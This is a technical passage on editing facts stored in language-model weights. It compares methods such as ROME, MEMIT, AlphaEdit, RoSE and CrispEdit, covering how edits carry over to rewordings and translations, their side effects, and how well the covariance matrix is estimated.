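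The gate strengthens the contrast between high and low α but can't change their order. It would remove the edit from most reworded names in Llama-2, as well as from neighbours. It also has to run every time the model does, so the result is no longer just a change to the weights.

Yan and colleagues instead change the keys. Their method, Robust Edit Pathway (REP), adds a small network called an adapter before W and trains it to move the keys of reworded names towards k*. A gate controls which tokens the adapter applies to. During development, the adapter tended to increase the similarity just by making keys longer, which raises α without improving the keys' direction. The training objective therefore divides each key by its length.

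With REP, ROME's success in Llama-2-7B rose from 61.0 to 88.0 per cent on rewordings that the adapter had seen in training, and from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent on new ones. The share of related facts left intact fell from 96.1 to 94.6 per cent. This share fell further in Qwen2-7B, from 95.6 to 91.0 per cent for ROME and from 92.5 to 76.4 per cent for EMMET. Moving keys towards k* improved robustness in Qwen2-7B, but it also brought unrelated keys closer to k*.

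### From English to other languages

Translating a subject's name is another way of rewording it. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English and calculated α for the same subjects in German, Chinese, Hindi and Urdu. In Llama-3.1-8B, α for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so an English edit changes the output at the keys for those languages by less than 8% of r. The values for Chinese lay between those for German and those for Hindi and Urdu.

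The paper links this to differences between the languages' key covariances. The more a language's covariance differed from English's, the lower its α tended to be. But the formula for α uses only the English C, so the other language's covariance doesn't affect α directly. A difference in covariance may be a sign that the two languages use different directions for the same subjects, though four languages are too few to establish how closely this difference is related to α.

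How often edits succeed only partly follows α. AlphaEdit made the new CounterFact answer more probable than the old one in 97.0 per cent of cases in English, 89.6 in German, 58.7 in Hindi, 57.9 in Chinese and 54.1 in Urdu. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50, so the last three figures don't show that the edit had much effect. ROME's scores follow α less closely. Its edits at layer 20 succeeded in only 50.8 per cent of cases in English, where α is 1, and in 72.6 per cent in German.

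One reason is that α measures only how much of the English change arrives, and the other language may need a different change. Let r₁ be the English residual and r₂ the one that an edit in the other language would have used. After the English edit, the output at the translated key still differs from its target by

r₂ − αr₁

Splitting r₂ into a part γr₁ parallel to the English residual and a part r₂⊥ perpendicular to it gives the squared length of this difference, relative to that of r₁:

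(γ − α)² + |r₂⊥|²/|r₁|²

A better α can reduce the first term but can't affect the second. Verma and colleagues found a large second term in every language and model they tested, and consider it the main obstacle. They also trained the models to bring the keys of different languages closer together, which raised α substantially but had mixed effects on edit success.

However, the second term may exaggerate the problem. Gradient descent finds one v* out of many that would produce the new answer, so two residuals can be nearly perpendicular and still have the same effect on the prediction. The method counts every difference from r₂ as an error, including differences that don't affect the answer.

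Editing facts in a batch makes them interfere with each other. Each translated key has one α for its own fact and one for each other fact in the batch. Verma and colleagues divided the combined size of the α values for other facts by the combined size of those for the matching facts. For MEMIT, this ratio was between 4 and 5 in German and between 8 and 20 in Hindi and Urdu. If the residuals are equally long and roughly perpendicular, a ratio of 4 means that the other facts together change the output at a typical translated key about four times as much as its own fact does.

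### The covariance trap

C⁻¹ might partly explain the low α of reworded and translated names. Liu and colleagues make this argument for the Euclidean choice when editing several facts about one subject, and they call the problem the *covariance trap*. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average shift between phrasings was 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity, compared with a tolerance of 23.3.

To see what these figures measure, consider one key k* and a rephrased prompt with the key k* + δ. Under a penalty of strength λ, the edit's output shifts by

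D = |r| × q/(λ + q) × |α − 1|, where α − 1 = k*ᵀC⁻¹δ/q

The shift thus depends on the size of the requested change, the fraction of it that the edit writes at k*, and how far the rephrased prompt's α is from 1. The covariance trap concerns only the last factor.

The proof leaves out the residual and the division by q. It uses the ratio of the length of C⁻¹δ to the length of δ, which depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation would halve the length of δ and double the length of C⁻¹δ, quadrupling the ratio without changing α. The proof's assumption that k*ᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero would also make α close to 1.

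The case therefore depends on the measured shifts of 26.1 and 17.4. Liu and colleagues do not report adjusting the penalty's strength when they replaced C with the identity. With the identity, the edit writes a fraction |k*|²/(1 + |k*|²) of the residual r, which can differ from the fraction it writes with C. If the identity version wrote a third less of r, that alone would explain the smaller shift.

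A shortfall that large could go unnoticed, but this seems unlikely. On the original declarative prompts, their full method with the identity succeeded in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.2 per cent for MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT that finds a single v* for all the edited facts about a subject. But the reworded names in Llama-2 show that an edit can often succeed with much less than the full r. Comparing the two matrices under exact constraints would settle the question, because both edits would then write all of r at k*.

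The tolerance of 23.3 is also only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues measured it by adding random noise to v* until the probability of the new answer fell below 90 per cent in too many trials. Random noise in thousands of dimensions has only a small component along any one direction, whereas the edit's shift lies along r, so the shift could lower that probability more than noise of the same length. But a model can still give the new answer when that answer's probability is below 90 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shift was 2.6 with C and 2.2 with the identity. Both exceeded the tolerance of 1.7, so by this criterion changing the matrix alone would not have fixed the problem.

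#### RoSE

The RoSE method combines the identity with a new way of finding v*. For each fact, it averages the gradients from eight differently worded prompts before combining the facts. The table shows its results on instruction-style questions. Efficacy is measured on the edited fact, paraphrase on reworded versions, and locality on unrelated facts.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
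|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 22.4 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Unedited | 26.5 | 36.9 | 65.0 |
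| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.4 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | RoSE | 83.2 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

RoSE also did better than MEMIT-Merge on a harder test with 893 questions about people in long conversations. RoSE's score for overlap with the correct answers was 21.9 in the 7B Qwen model and 24.5 in Llama, while MEMIT-Merge scored 15.9 and 14.4.

The gains are consistent, but they don't all come from dropping C. When Liu and colleagues removed either part of RoSE, efficacy and paraphrase scores fell, though each part alone still did better than MEMIT-Merge. The averaged gradients raised the tolerance in the 7B Qwen model to more than 27, which is above the average shift of 26.1 measured with C. Better training of v* might therefore have been enough to bring the average shift within the tolerance, provided it didn't also increase the shift. The ablation suggests that using the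 identity brings a further benefit for this task, but the same doubt about the strength of the penalty applies.

#### Is C redundant?

The evidence that the identity is safe for other subjects is weaker. Locality scores differ little between the methods in the table, and even plain MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored within a point of the unedited models. The test uses unrelated facts, as zsRE does, and a test with close neighbours would be more informative.

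The keys of different subjects have a low average cosine, 0.04, but some pairs are much closer. Liu and colleagues report cosines of around 0.5 for pairs such as the iPhone 11 and iPhone 16. With the identity, α equals the cosine when two keys have the same length, so one phone would receive about half of an edit to the other. After they edited a model to answer that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also gave Musk as the source of the iPhone 11. A model edited with MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, made the same mistake. This is evidence that C doesn't reliably keep edits from affecting close neighbours, but a single case can't show that it never helps.

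Even an average cosine of 0.04 isn't especially small for vectors this long. Each key in the 7B Qwen model has 18,944 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.007. If the average cosine is 0.04, the average squared cosine is at least 0.0016, about 30 times what it would be if the other subjects' keys were spread evenly over all directions. A new subject's key therefore lies along directions that are more common than average among other subjects' keys. Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, that near-orthogonality places the new key in the null space of C and so makes it unnecessary to project out the directions of ordinary keys.

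The covariance trap also depends on editing several facts about the same subject. A single v* must then produce several answers, and the gradients for the different facts are nearly perpendicular, which leaves little tolerance for error. For isolated edits, the tolerance was 92.9 in the 7B Qwen model and 10.2 in Llama, about four times the shifts measured with C. This wide tolerance lets isolated edits survive rephrasing, as Liu and colleagues accept, but they attribute it to overfitting, because the model tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject appears. Their measurements give little reason to replace C when editing one fact per subject.

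## Which side effects does the covariance not measure?

The model's answers can change even when the expected disturbance at one layer is small. The expected disturbance is an average over ordinary text, so a single subject contributes almost nothing to it. Later layers can also turn a small change in this layer's output into a large change in the prediction.

### Other facts about the same subject

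Prompts about the Space Needle's height or architect share the edited key, so they receive almost all of r. Changing C can't prevent this, because every edit that writes the new fact has u·k* = 1.

Only the choice of v* can protect the tower's other facts. ROME relies on the KL term for this. Meng and colleagues give the term a weight of 100, but they compute it on a single generic prompt.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured how often these other facts survive. They edited 1,683 facts in GPT-J, one at a time, and then asked the model about unrelated properties of the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour after an edit to its location. The table shows how often the right answer remained more probable than the one the edit had written in. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

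| GPT-J | Similar subjects (neighbourhood score) | Other facts about the edited subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 79.5 | 11.9 |
| MEMIT | 82.5 | 17.4 |
| PMET | 81.5 | 27.7 |

After most ROME and MEMIT edits, the model prefers the new answer to the right one even when the new answer can't possibly fit the question. For example, it gives New York as the Eiffel Tower's colour. With ROME, the average probability on these prompts was 48.4 per cent for the wrong answer and 3.3 per cent for the right one. The neighbourhood score doesn't detect these errors and shows almost no damage from either method.

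A better v* might avoid many of these side effects. If the layer's output changes by a small vector r, the right answer's lead over "Paris" on a question about the tower's height changes by approximately a·r, where a is the gradient of that lead with respect to the output. An r perpendicular to a would therefore leave the lead nearly unchanged. The layer's output has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL, so r could be perpendicular to the gradients for many facts at once. But the person making the edit would have to list those facts, and the approximation may fail if r is large.

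Some other facts about the subject should change with the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that if Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. His birthplace should stay the same, but it shares his key, so again only v* can separate the facts that should change from those that shouldn't. ROME produces some of the wanted changes. After Meng and colleagues used it to edit GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model also placed Loch Lomond nearby.

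Other consequences concern different subjects. If Rome moved from Italy to France, the Colosseum would be in France too. The Colosseum has its own key, and any change to the layer's output for that key adds to the expected disturbance, even a change that would make the edited model consistent.

### Several edits to one subject

Several edits to one subject collide at the same key, and MEMIT writes only a fraction of their average residual, r̄. With n facts, it changes the output at k* by

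r̄ nq/(λ + nq)

As n grows, MEMIT comes closer to writing all of r̄, but r̄ contains less of each fact's residual. If the residuals are perpendicular, r̄ contains half of each one when there are two facts and a tenth when there are ten.

Dong, Shen and Xia (*MEMIT-Merge*, 2025) tested this with 100 invented facts about one man, John Smith, such as who his father was. For comparison, they used the same 100 relations and answers but made each fact about a different person. MEMIT's success rate on the John Smith facts dropped sharply when just two were edited in a batch, and was below 50 per cent with ten. The success rate for facts about different people barely changed with batch size.

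Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one v* for all the new facts about a subject by minimising the sum of −log P over those facts. It then applies MEMIT's usual formula. The facts no longer require contradictory outputs, but a single vector has to encode all of them. The table shows the percentage of successful edits in batches of 100.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, same subject | MEMIT-Merge, same subject |
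|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |

Dong and colleagues also report that MEMIT-Merge's success rate stays above 90 per cent where MEMIT's falls to about 50, but this can't apply to batches of 100. At that size, MEMIT-Merge nearly doubles MEMIT's success rate but still fails on 29 to 49 per cent of the edits. It succeeds on only 32 to 44 per cent of paraphrases. However, making a hundred simultaneous changes to the facts about one person is an extreme test, and updating a real profile would need far fewer.

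MEMIT's specificity on the John Smith facts was 98 to 100 per cent. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the low success rate, since edits that have little effect also do little damage. Their specificity questions are about other people and unrelated facts, so they don't measure whether the edits changed other facts about John Smith.

Wording can separate the keys somewhat. In "The name of the father of John Smith", the relation comes before the subject, so it can affect the key. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average distance between John Smith's keys for different relations was zero when his name came first and 10.5 with this wording. The average distance between different people's keys was about 26. If all the keys had the same length and different people's keys were perpendicular, a distance of 10.5 would mean a cosine of about 0.84. Dong and colleagues found that edits succeeded more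 often when keys were further apart, as expected from the formula for two nearly parallel keys.

Writing the facts one after another doesn't avoid the collision. Suppose ROME first writes v₁* at the Space Needle's key and later writes v₂*. The direction u is the same both times, so the total change to the weights is

(v₁* − Wk*)uᵀ + (v₂* − v₁*)uᵀ = (v₂* − Wk*)uᵀ

The first value cancels, so the first fact survives only if the search for v₂*, which starts from the already edited model, happens to preserve it.

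Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found this kind of overwriting with ROME, MEMIT and PMET. The first edit in a sequence did much worse when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. They also varied how many facts MEMIT edited per subject in GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits fixed. As the number per subject rose from one to three, efficacy and generalisation fell, but the neighbourhood score and the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

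CounterFact would rarely reveal this problem, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, S²RKE, with 4.9 per subject.

### When the edited subject appears earlier in the text

An edit can also affect a prompt about another subject if the edited subject appears earlier in the text. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

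The propagation scalar doesn't measure this effect. The keys for "Obama" may have an α of zero, in which case the edit doesn't change the layer's output there. But the edited layer still adds r at the last token of "Louvre", and attention in later layers can carry that change to the word being predicted.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the effect with CounterFact+, their version of CounterFact, which adds the edited sentence before each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, one prompt became "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the neighbourhood scores as percentages.

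| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, capped fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, capped fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The extra sentence lowers the score even in unedited models, perhaps because they tend to repeat recent words, so the edit's effect is the difference from the unedited model in the same column. For ROME in GPT-J, that difference is 4 points without the extra sentence and 30 with it.

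They also computed the KL divergence between the models' predictions before and after editing, which measures changes across all possible next words. On the original prompts in GPT-2 XL, ROME's divergence was about a fifth of that for capped fine-tuning. When the edited sentence came before the prompts, it was about three and a half times as large. ROME confines its changes to the subject better than fine-tuning does, but the change at the subject can affect everything that follows.

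Wang and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-J two years later with similar results. With the edited sentence placed before the prompt, the neighbourhood score was 62.0 before editing, 30.4 after ROME and 30.6 after MEMIT. They then looked for the cause in the attention modules. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores to produce weights, which determine how much the head reads from each token. If adding r raises the subject's score by 3, the subject's weight relative to the other tokens becomes about 20 times as large.

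Attention did shift towards the edited subject. In the most affected heads, the increase in attention to the subject's last token had a correlation of 0.55 with the probability of the wrong answer. To test whether the shift caused the errors, Wang and colleagues copied attention weights from the unedited model into ten consecutive layers of the edited one, both for the prompts with a distracting sentence and for the questions about the subject's other properties. In both tests, the right answer's probability rose by at least 28.6 per cent of its previous value and the wrong answer's fell by at least 54.0 per cent. Misdirected attention therefore explains a large part of the problem, though probably not all of it.

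Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for v* that discourages large changes in attention in the heads that shift most. Across five models and five editing methods, SADR improved the scores on the two tests by up to 130.9 and 295.8 per cent, while edit success fell by only 0.19 per cent. SADR targets the right part of the edit, because the problem comes from r and a different C would not remove it.

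### Equal changes with unequal effects

The expected disturbance does not account for how much each output direction matters to the model's predictions. Weighting the directions by importance does not change the minimal edit once the editor has fixed v*, but it can if the editor is also free to choose the change in output.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom. It fine-tunes five MLP layers on the new facts, without computing k* or v*, and restricts each training step to weight changes that should barely affect the model's predictions on ordinary text.

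To find these changes, CrispEdit uses curvature, which describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. The usual measure is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Using only this matrix assumes that the unedited weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. Ikram and colleagues therefore replace the change in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part that is linear in the model's outputs. For the standard language-model loss, this divergence equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The restriction thus preserves the model's predictions whether or not they are correct.

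The curvature of this divergence is still far too large a matrix to store, so CrispEdit approximates it with K-FAC, using C and the gradient matrix G. Let cᵢ be an eigenvalue of C and gⱼ an eigenvalue of G. A weight change that turns input direction i into output direction j then has curvature

cᵢgⱼ

At every step, CrispEdit removes the parts of the gradient for which this product is above a threshold.

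A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this differs from using C alone. Let C = diag(4, 0.25) and G = diag(1, 0.01), so that predictions depend much more on the first output. The curvatures are:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 4 | 0.04 |
| Second input | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

AlphaEdit, with a threshold of 1 on C, would prevent any change to the weights on the first input. CrispEdit, with a threshold of 0.3 on the product, would prevent changes only to the weight from the first input to the first output. The weight from the first input to the second output could still change, because the predictions hardly depend on that output.

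Ikram and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Any change to one layer that leaves its outputs exactly the same on the chosen text also has zero curvature, so CrispEdit permits every change that AlphaEdit permits. But the proof concerns exact null spaces, and C usually has none. When the methods use thresholds instead, the permitted changes depend on where each method sets its cut-off, and one set need not contain the other.

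They compared curvature with C directly in LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing, using different matrices to restrict the changes. For each matrix, they varied the threshold and measured accuracy on both tasks. K-FAC came reasonably close to the exact curvature, while the covariance of activations gave a clearly worse trade-off. This is good evidence for including G, since only the restriction differed, but learning to classify clothing is very different from editing a fact.

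The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits from zsRE. A language model judged whether the edited model's generated answers were correct, with and without a question-answering context. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems. Adam-NSCL is a fine-tuning method that uses only the covariance of the layer's inputs to restrict changes.

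| Method | Edits, with context | Edits, without context | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit wrote the most facts and preserved both general abilities, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of G. Adam-NSCL, the closest match, did worse here than unrestricted fine-tuning on both the edits and arithmetic. Its settings may have been poor, since a restriction meant to protect old abilities shouldn't reduce them. C alone can't explain MEMIT's collapse, because in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* MEMIT wrote 6,000 facts jointly in the same model with a 96.4 per cent success rate.

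CrispEdit's advantage in edit success also depends on how the edits are tested. Without the question-answering context, its success rate on CounterFact was 38.4 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for AlphaEdit. On WikiBigEdit, another set of factual edits, CrispEdit's rate was 28.4 per cent and AlphaEdit's was 73.9 per cent. CrispEdit still preserved general abilities much better on both datasets.

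Curvature doesn't solve the problem of rare subjects. Like C, it is an average over a sample of text, which may never mention the Space Needle. The general-ability benchmarks don't test other facts about the edited subjects, so the kind of damage Wang and colleagues found could go unnoticed.

### Representation shattering

An edit can also damage how a model represents related things. These representations often form a regular shape, such as a ring for the months of the year. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, propose that edits harm a model's other abilities by distorting these shapes. They call this distortion *representation shattering*.

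To test the idea, they created 2,048 entities and arranged them in three random circular orders. In each order, every entity was related to its four nearest neighbours on each side, giving it 24 relations in total. They then trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these relations. The model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the order, and its representations formed rings that matched the circular orders.

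Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change an entity's neighbour to one that was between one and four places away from the correct one. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between representations before and after the edit. If T is the table of distances between all pairs of entities before the edit and T′ is the same table afterwards, the distortion is

R = |T′ − T|/|T|

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The next table shows the results for relations in a circular order that the edit didn't involve.

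| Distance between old and new answer | Distortion R | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 |

A single edit that moved the answer by two places destroyed most of the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. Correcting the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion explained about 90 per cent of the variance in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

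This strong relationship doesn't establish that the distortion caused the errors. Nishi and colleagues note that increasing the edit distance increases both the distortion and the errors, which they consider compelling evidence for a causal link but not proof. A more distant answer may require a longer r, which could damage the representations and the predictions separately.

It is also unclear how much of this damage the covariance does not measure. The expected disturbance would also rise if distant answers needed a longer r. It tends to be larger in a small network, where q is lower on average, so the same edit would usually affect other keys much less in a layer with thousands of neurons.

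Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to change the answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. The larger the shift, the more the ring of months lost its shape and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a reasoning benchmark.

However, each version of this experiment made 36 edits in successive batches of four, with three different answers for every starting month. The three prompts for January share a key at "January", so their edits also conflict with each other. The results show that distortion and lost ability occur together in a real model, but not that distorting the ring lowers the benchmark score.

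## Which text should the covariance be estimated on, and how much of it?

C is an average over a sample of text, and the person making the edit chooses the sample. If the sample contains no program code, an edit can disturb the model's processing of code without increasing the expected disturbance computed from C. Inverting C makes this more likely, because C⁻¹ directs the edit towards neurons that are only weakly active on the sample, and some of those neurons may be strongly active on code.

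A layer with three uncorrelated neurons shows the effect. Let k* be (1, 1, 1), and let the neurons have these mean squared activations:

| Neuron | On Wikipedia | On code |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 0.01 | 4 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If C comes from Wikipedia alone, u is (0.002, 0.798, 0.200), so the edit relies mostly on the second neuron. The expected disturbance is only 0.008|r|² on Wikipedia but 2.55|r|² on code, where the output at a typical token changes by 1.6|r|, more than at the edited key. If 2 per cent of the sample is code, the second neuron's average rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and the edit shifts most of its weight to the third neuron. This lowers the disturbance on code to 0.39|r|² and raises it on Wikipedia to 0.02|r|². Even a small share of code can greatly reduce the disturbance on code, provided the layer has other neurons with low averages that the edit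 can use.

### The Wikipedia sample

For ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 keys from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, taken at every token and not just at the names of subjects. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues report 100,000 samples for GPT-J and 50,000 for GPT-NeoX, but each sample is apparently a whole passage. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put MEMIT's total at about 44 million keys per layer, or 440 per sample. A GPT-J layer has 16,384 neurons, so 100,000 keys would be about six per neuron, and 44 million would be about 2,700.

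Gupta and colleagues report that collecting 44 million keys on a single GPU takes six hours per layer in GPT-J, or 36 hours for the six layers that MEMIT edits. Llama-2-7B takes about 40 hours. This delays the first edit to any new model by more than a day. Collecting the keys for all layers in one pass through the model, as the algorithm that Kwon and colleagues use does, would avoid much of this time without reducing the sample.

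### How many keys are enough?

With fewer keys than neurons, the estimate of C has no inverse. Each key adds a rank-one matrix, so n keys span at most n directions, and the sample contains no activity in the remaining directions. An edit along one of those directions would appear to change nothing, even if it affected other text.

With as many keys as neurons, the covariance can usually be inverted, but the inverse can still be very inaccurate because of errors in the smallest eigenvalues. If the true mean square along some direction is 0.01 and the sample gives 0.001, the inverse gives that direction ten times the weight it should have. The minimisation then increases the error, because it favours directions whose activity the sample has underestimated.

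Radar engineers met the same problem as ROME's with antenna arrays. An array combines the signals from d sensors using a list of weights w, which should pass a wanted signal v unchanged while letting through as little noise as possible. *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) states the task as minimising the noise power wᴴΣw subject to wᴴv = 1, where Σ is the covariance of the noise and H denotes the conjugate transpose. In ROME, v corresponds to the edited key and w to u.

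In 1974 Reed, Mallett and Brennan worked out what happens when engineers estimate Σ from n independent Gaussian samples. The ratio of the achieved signal quality to the best possible has a distribution that depends only on n and d, not on Σ. From the form of it that Besson gives, the true noise power averages

n/(n − d + 1), or about 1/(1 − d/n)

times the minimum. The well-known rule of thumb, which *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) restates, is that about two samples per sensor lose 3 decibels, or half the signal quality.

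Radar signals are complex numbers and keys are real, but the result is nearly the same for real data. Investors solve the same problem to find the portfolio with the lowest variance, with a vector of ones in place of k* because the fractions invested in each asset must add up to one. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) gives an inflation factor that depends only on the number of assets and the number of days in the estimation sample, and that grows without limit as the two numbers approach each other. Near that point, the error also varies greatly between samples, according to *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*.

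A small sample increases the disturbance an edit causes, but an estimate from that same sample understates it. For n Gaussian keys of dimension d, the estimated minimum disturbance is about 1 − d/n times the true minimum, while the resulting edit's true expected disturbance is 1/(1 − d/n) times that minimum. With two keys per neuron, the estimate is a quarter of the edit's true expected disturbance. Real data need not follow the formula. For portfolios of 49 industries and 250 days of data, *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) reports that the true variance was 1.23 times the predicted variance, after dividing out a common factor, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 1.55.

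### Editing with far fewer keys

Gupta and colleagues tested how small the sample can be. They edited CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, using C estimated from samples of different sizes. The table shows their results for 1,000 single edits with EMMET. For a single fact, EMMET uses ROME's formula, which they applied over several layers. The second column gives the Gaussian prediction for the true disturbance, relative to the minimum.

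| Keys per neuron | Predicted disturbance | Efficacy, GPT-J | Generalisation, GPT-J | Neighbourhood score, GPT-J | Neighbourhood score, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 10,000 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 75.2 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 76.6 | 56.7 |
| 44 million keys in all | 1.0 | 99.9 | 95.0 | 77.6 | 59.0 |

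With one key per neuron, every score is close to 50, the level of chance. The formula can still produce an edit, but the edit ruins the model's predictions. Two keys per neuron restore efficacy completely, while the neighbourhood score recovers more slowly as keys are added, as expected if the extra disturbance falls on other keys.

Gupta and colleagues say that two keys per neuron work nearly as well as the full sample in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and they recommend ten as a general rule, which is still less than 0.4 per cent of 44 million. They also say that EMMET keeps at least 95 per cent of its full performance in Llama-2-7B with only two, but their figures for single edits give 92 per cent (an overall score of 74.4, against 80.8 with the full sample). The overall score is also a lenient measure of the covariance matrix, because the matrix is meant to preserve existing behaviour and the score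 weights efficacy and generalisation as heavily as the neighbourhood score.

MEMIT behaves differently. Because it penalises disturbance, a bad estimate of C can change how much of each fact it writes. In GPT-2 XL, cutting the sample to two keys per neuron raised generalisation for single facts from 86.6 to 92.5 and lowered the neighbourhood score from 71.1 to 67.1. This is probably because a small sample inflates q, also by about 1/(1 − d/n), and MEMIT writes the fraction q/(λ + q) of the residual. For an average key in GPT-J, doubling q would raise this fraction from 52 to 69 per cent. Using a small sample therefore has a similar effect to reducing λ.

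MEMIT needed more keys in Llama-2-7B, where two per neuron gave an efficacy of only 72.5 on single facts, compared with 96.6 for the full sample. For batches of fewer than ten facts, small samples sometimes gave a matrix with no inverse, even with more keys than the layer had neurons, because many keys were nearly linearly dependent. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding a small regularisation term to the matrix before inverting it.

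The usual regularisation term is εI, which adds a small number ε to every eigenvalue. If ε is 0.01, misestimating an eigenvalue of 0.01 as 0.001 changes its inverse from 50 to 91, instead of from 100 to 1,000. But the edit then treats all directions with eigenvalues well below ε alike, and as ε grows, it approaches the Euclidean edit. A little regularisation may help even when the inverse exists. With ten keys per neuron and the added term, MEMIT's overall score on single facts in Llama-2-7B was 83.8, compared with 79.0 with 44 million keys and no such term.

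The Gaussian formula is probably too optimistic for language models. Tokens from the same article share a topic and repeat the same names, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent samples. At MEMIT's average of 440 tokens per passage, two keys per neuron in GPT-J would come from only about 75 passages. Activations also tend to include rare, very large values, and Besson shows that heavy-tailed samples increase the loss. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether a small sample harms the model's general abilities or sequential edits, where poorly estimated directions could matter most.

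### Replacing Wikipedia

Adding more Wikipedia articles reduces sampling error, but it can't protect directions that appear only in code or mathematics. Kwon and colleagues therefore changed the text without changing the editor.

Kwon and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct because its developers have published its pretraining data, OLMo-Mix. The mixture is 95.4 per cent web text, 2.1 per cent code, 2.1 per cent scientific papers, 0.6 per cent mathematics and 0.1 per cent Wikipedia. They computed a separate C from 100,000 tokens of each component, then added the five matrices weighted by these shares. The weighted sum has the same expected value as a C computed from a sample of the whole mixture, but it avoids estimating the contribution of mathematics from a few hundred tokens.

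The table shows results after MEMIT jointly wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits. Generalisation is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly on paraphrases, and specificity is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the original answer is still the top prediction. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The last row uses text the model generated itself.

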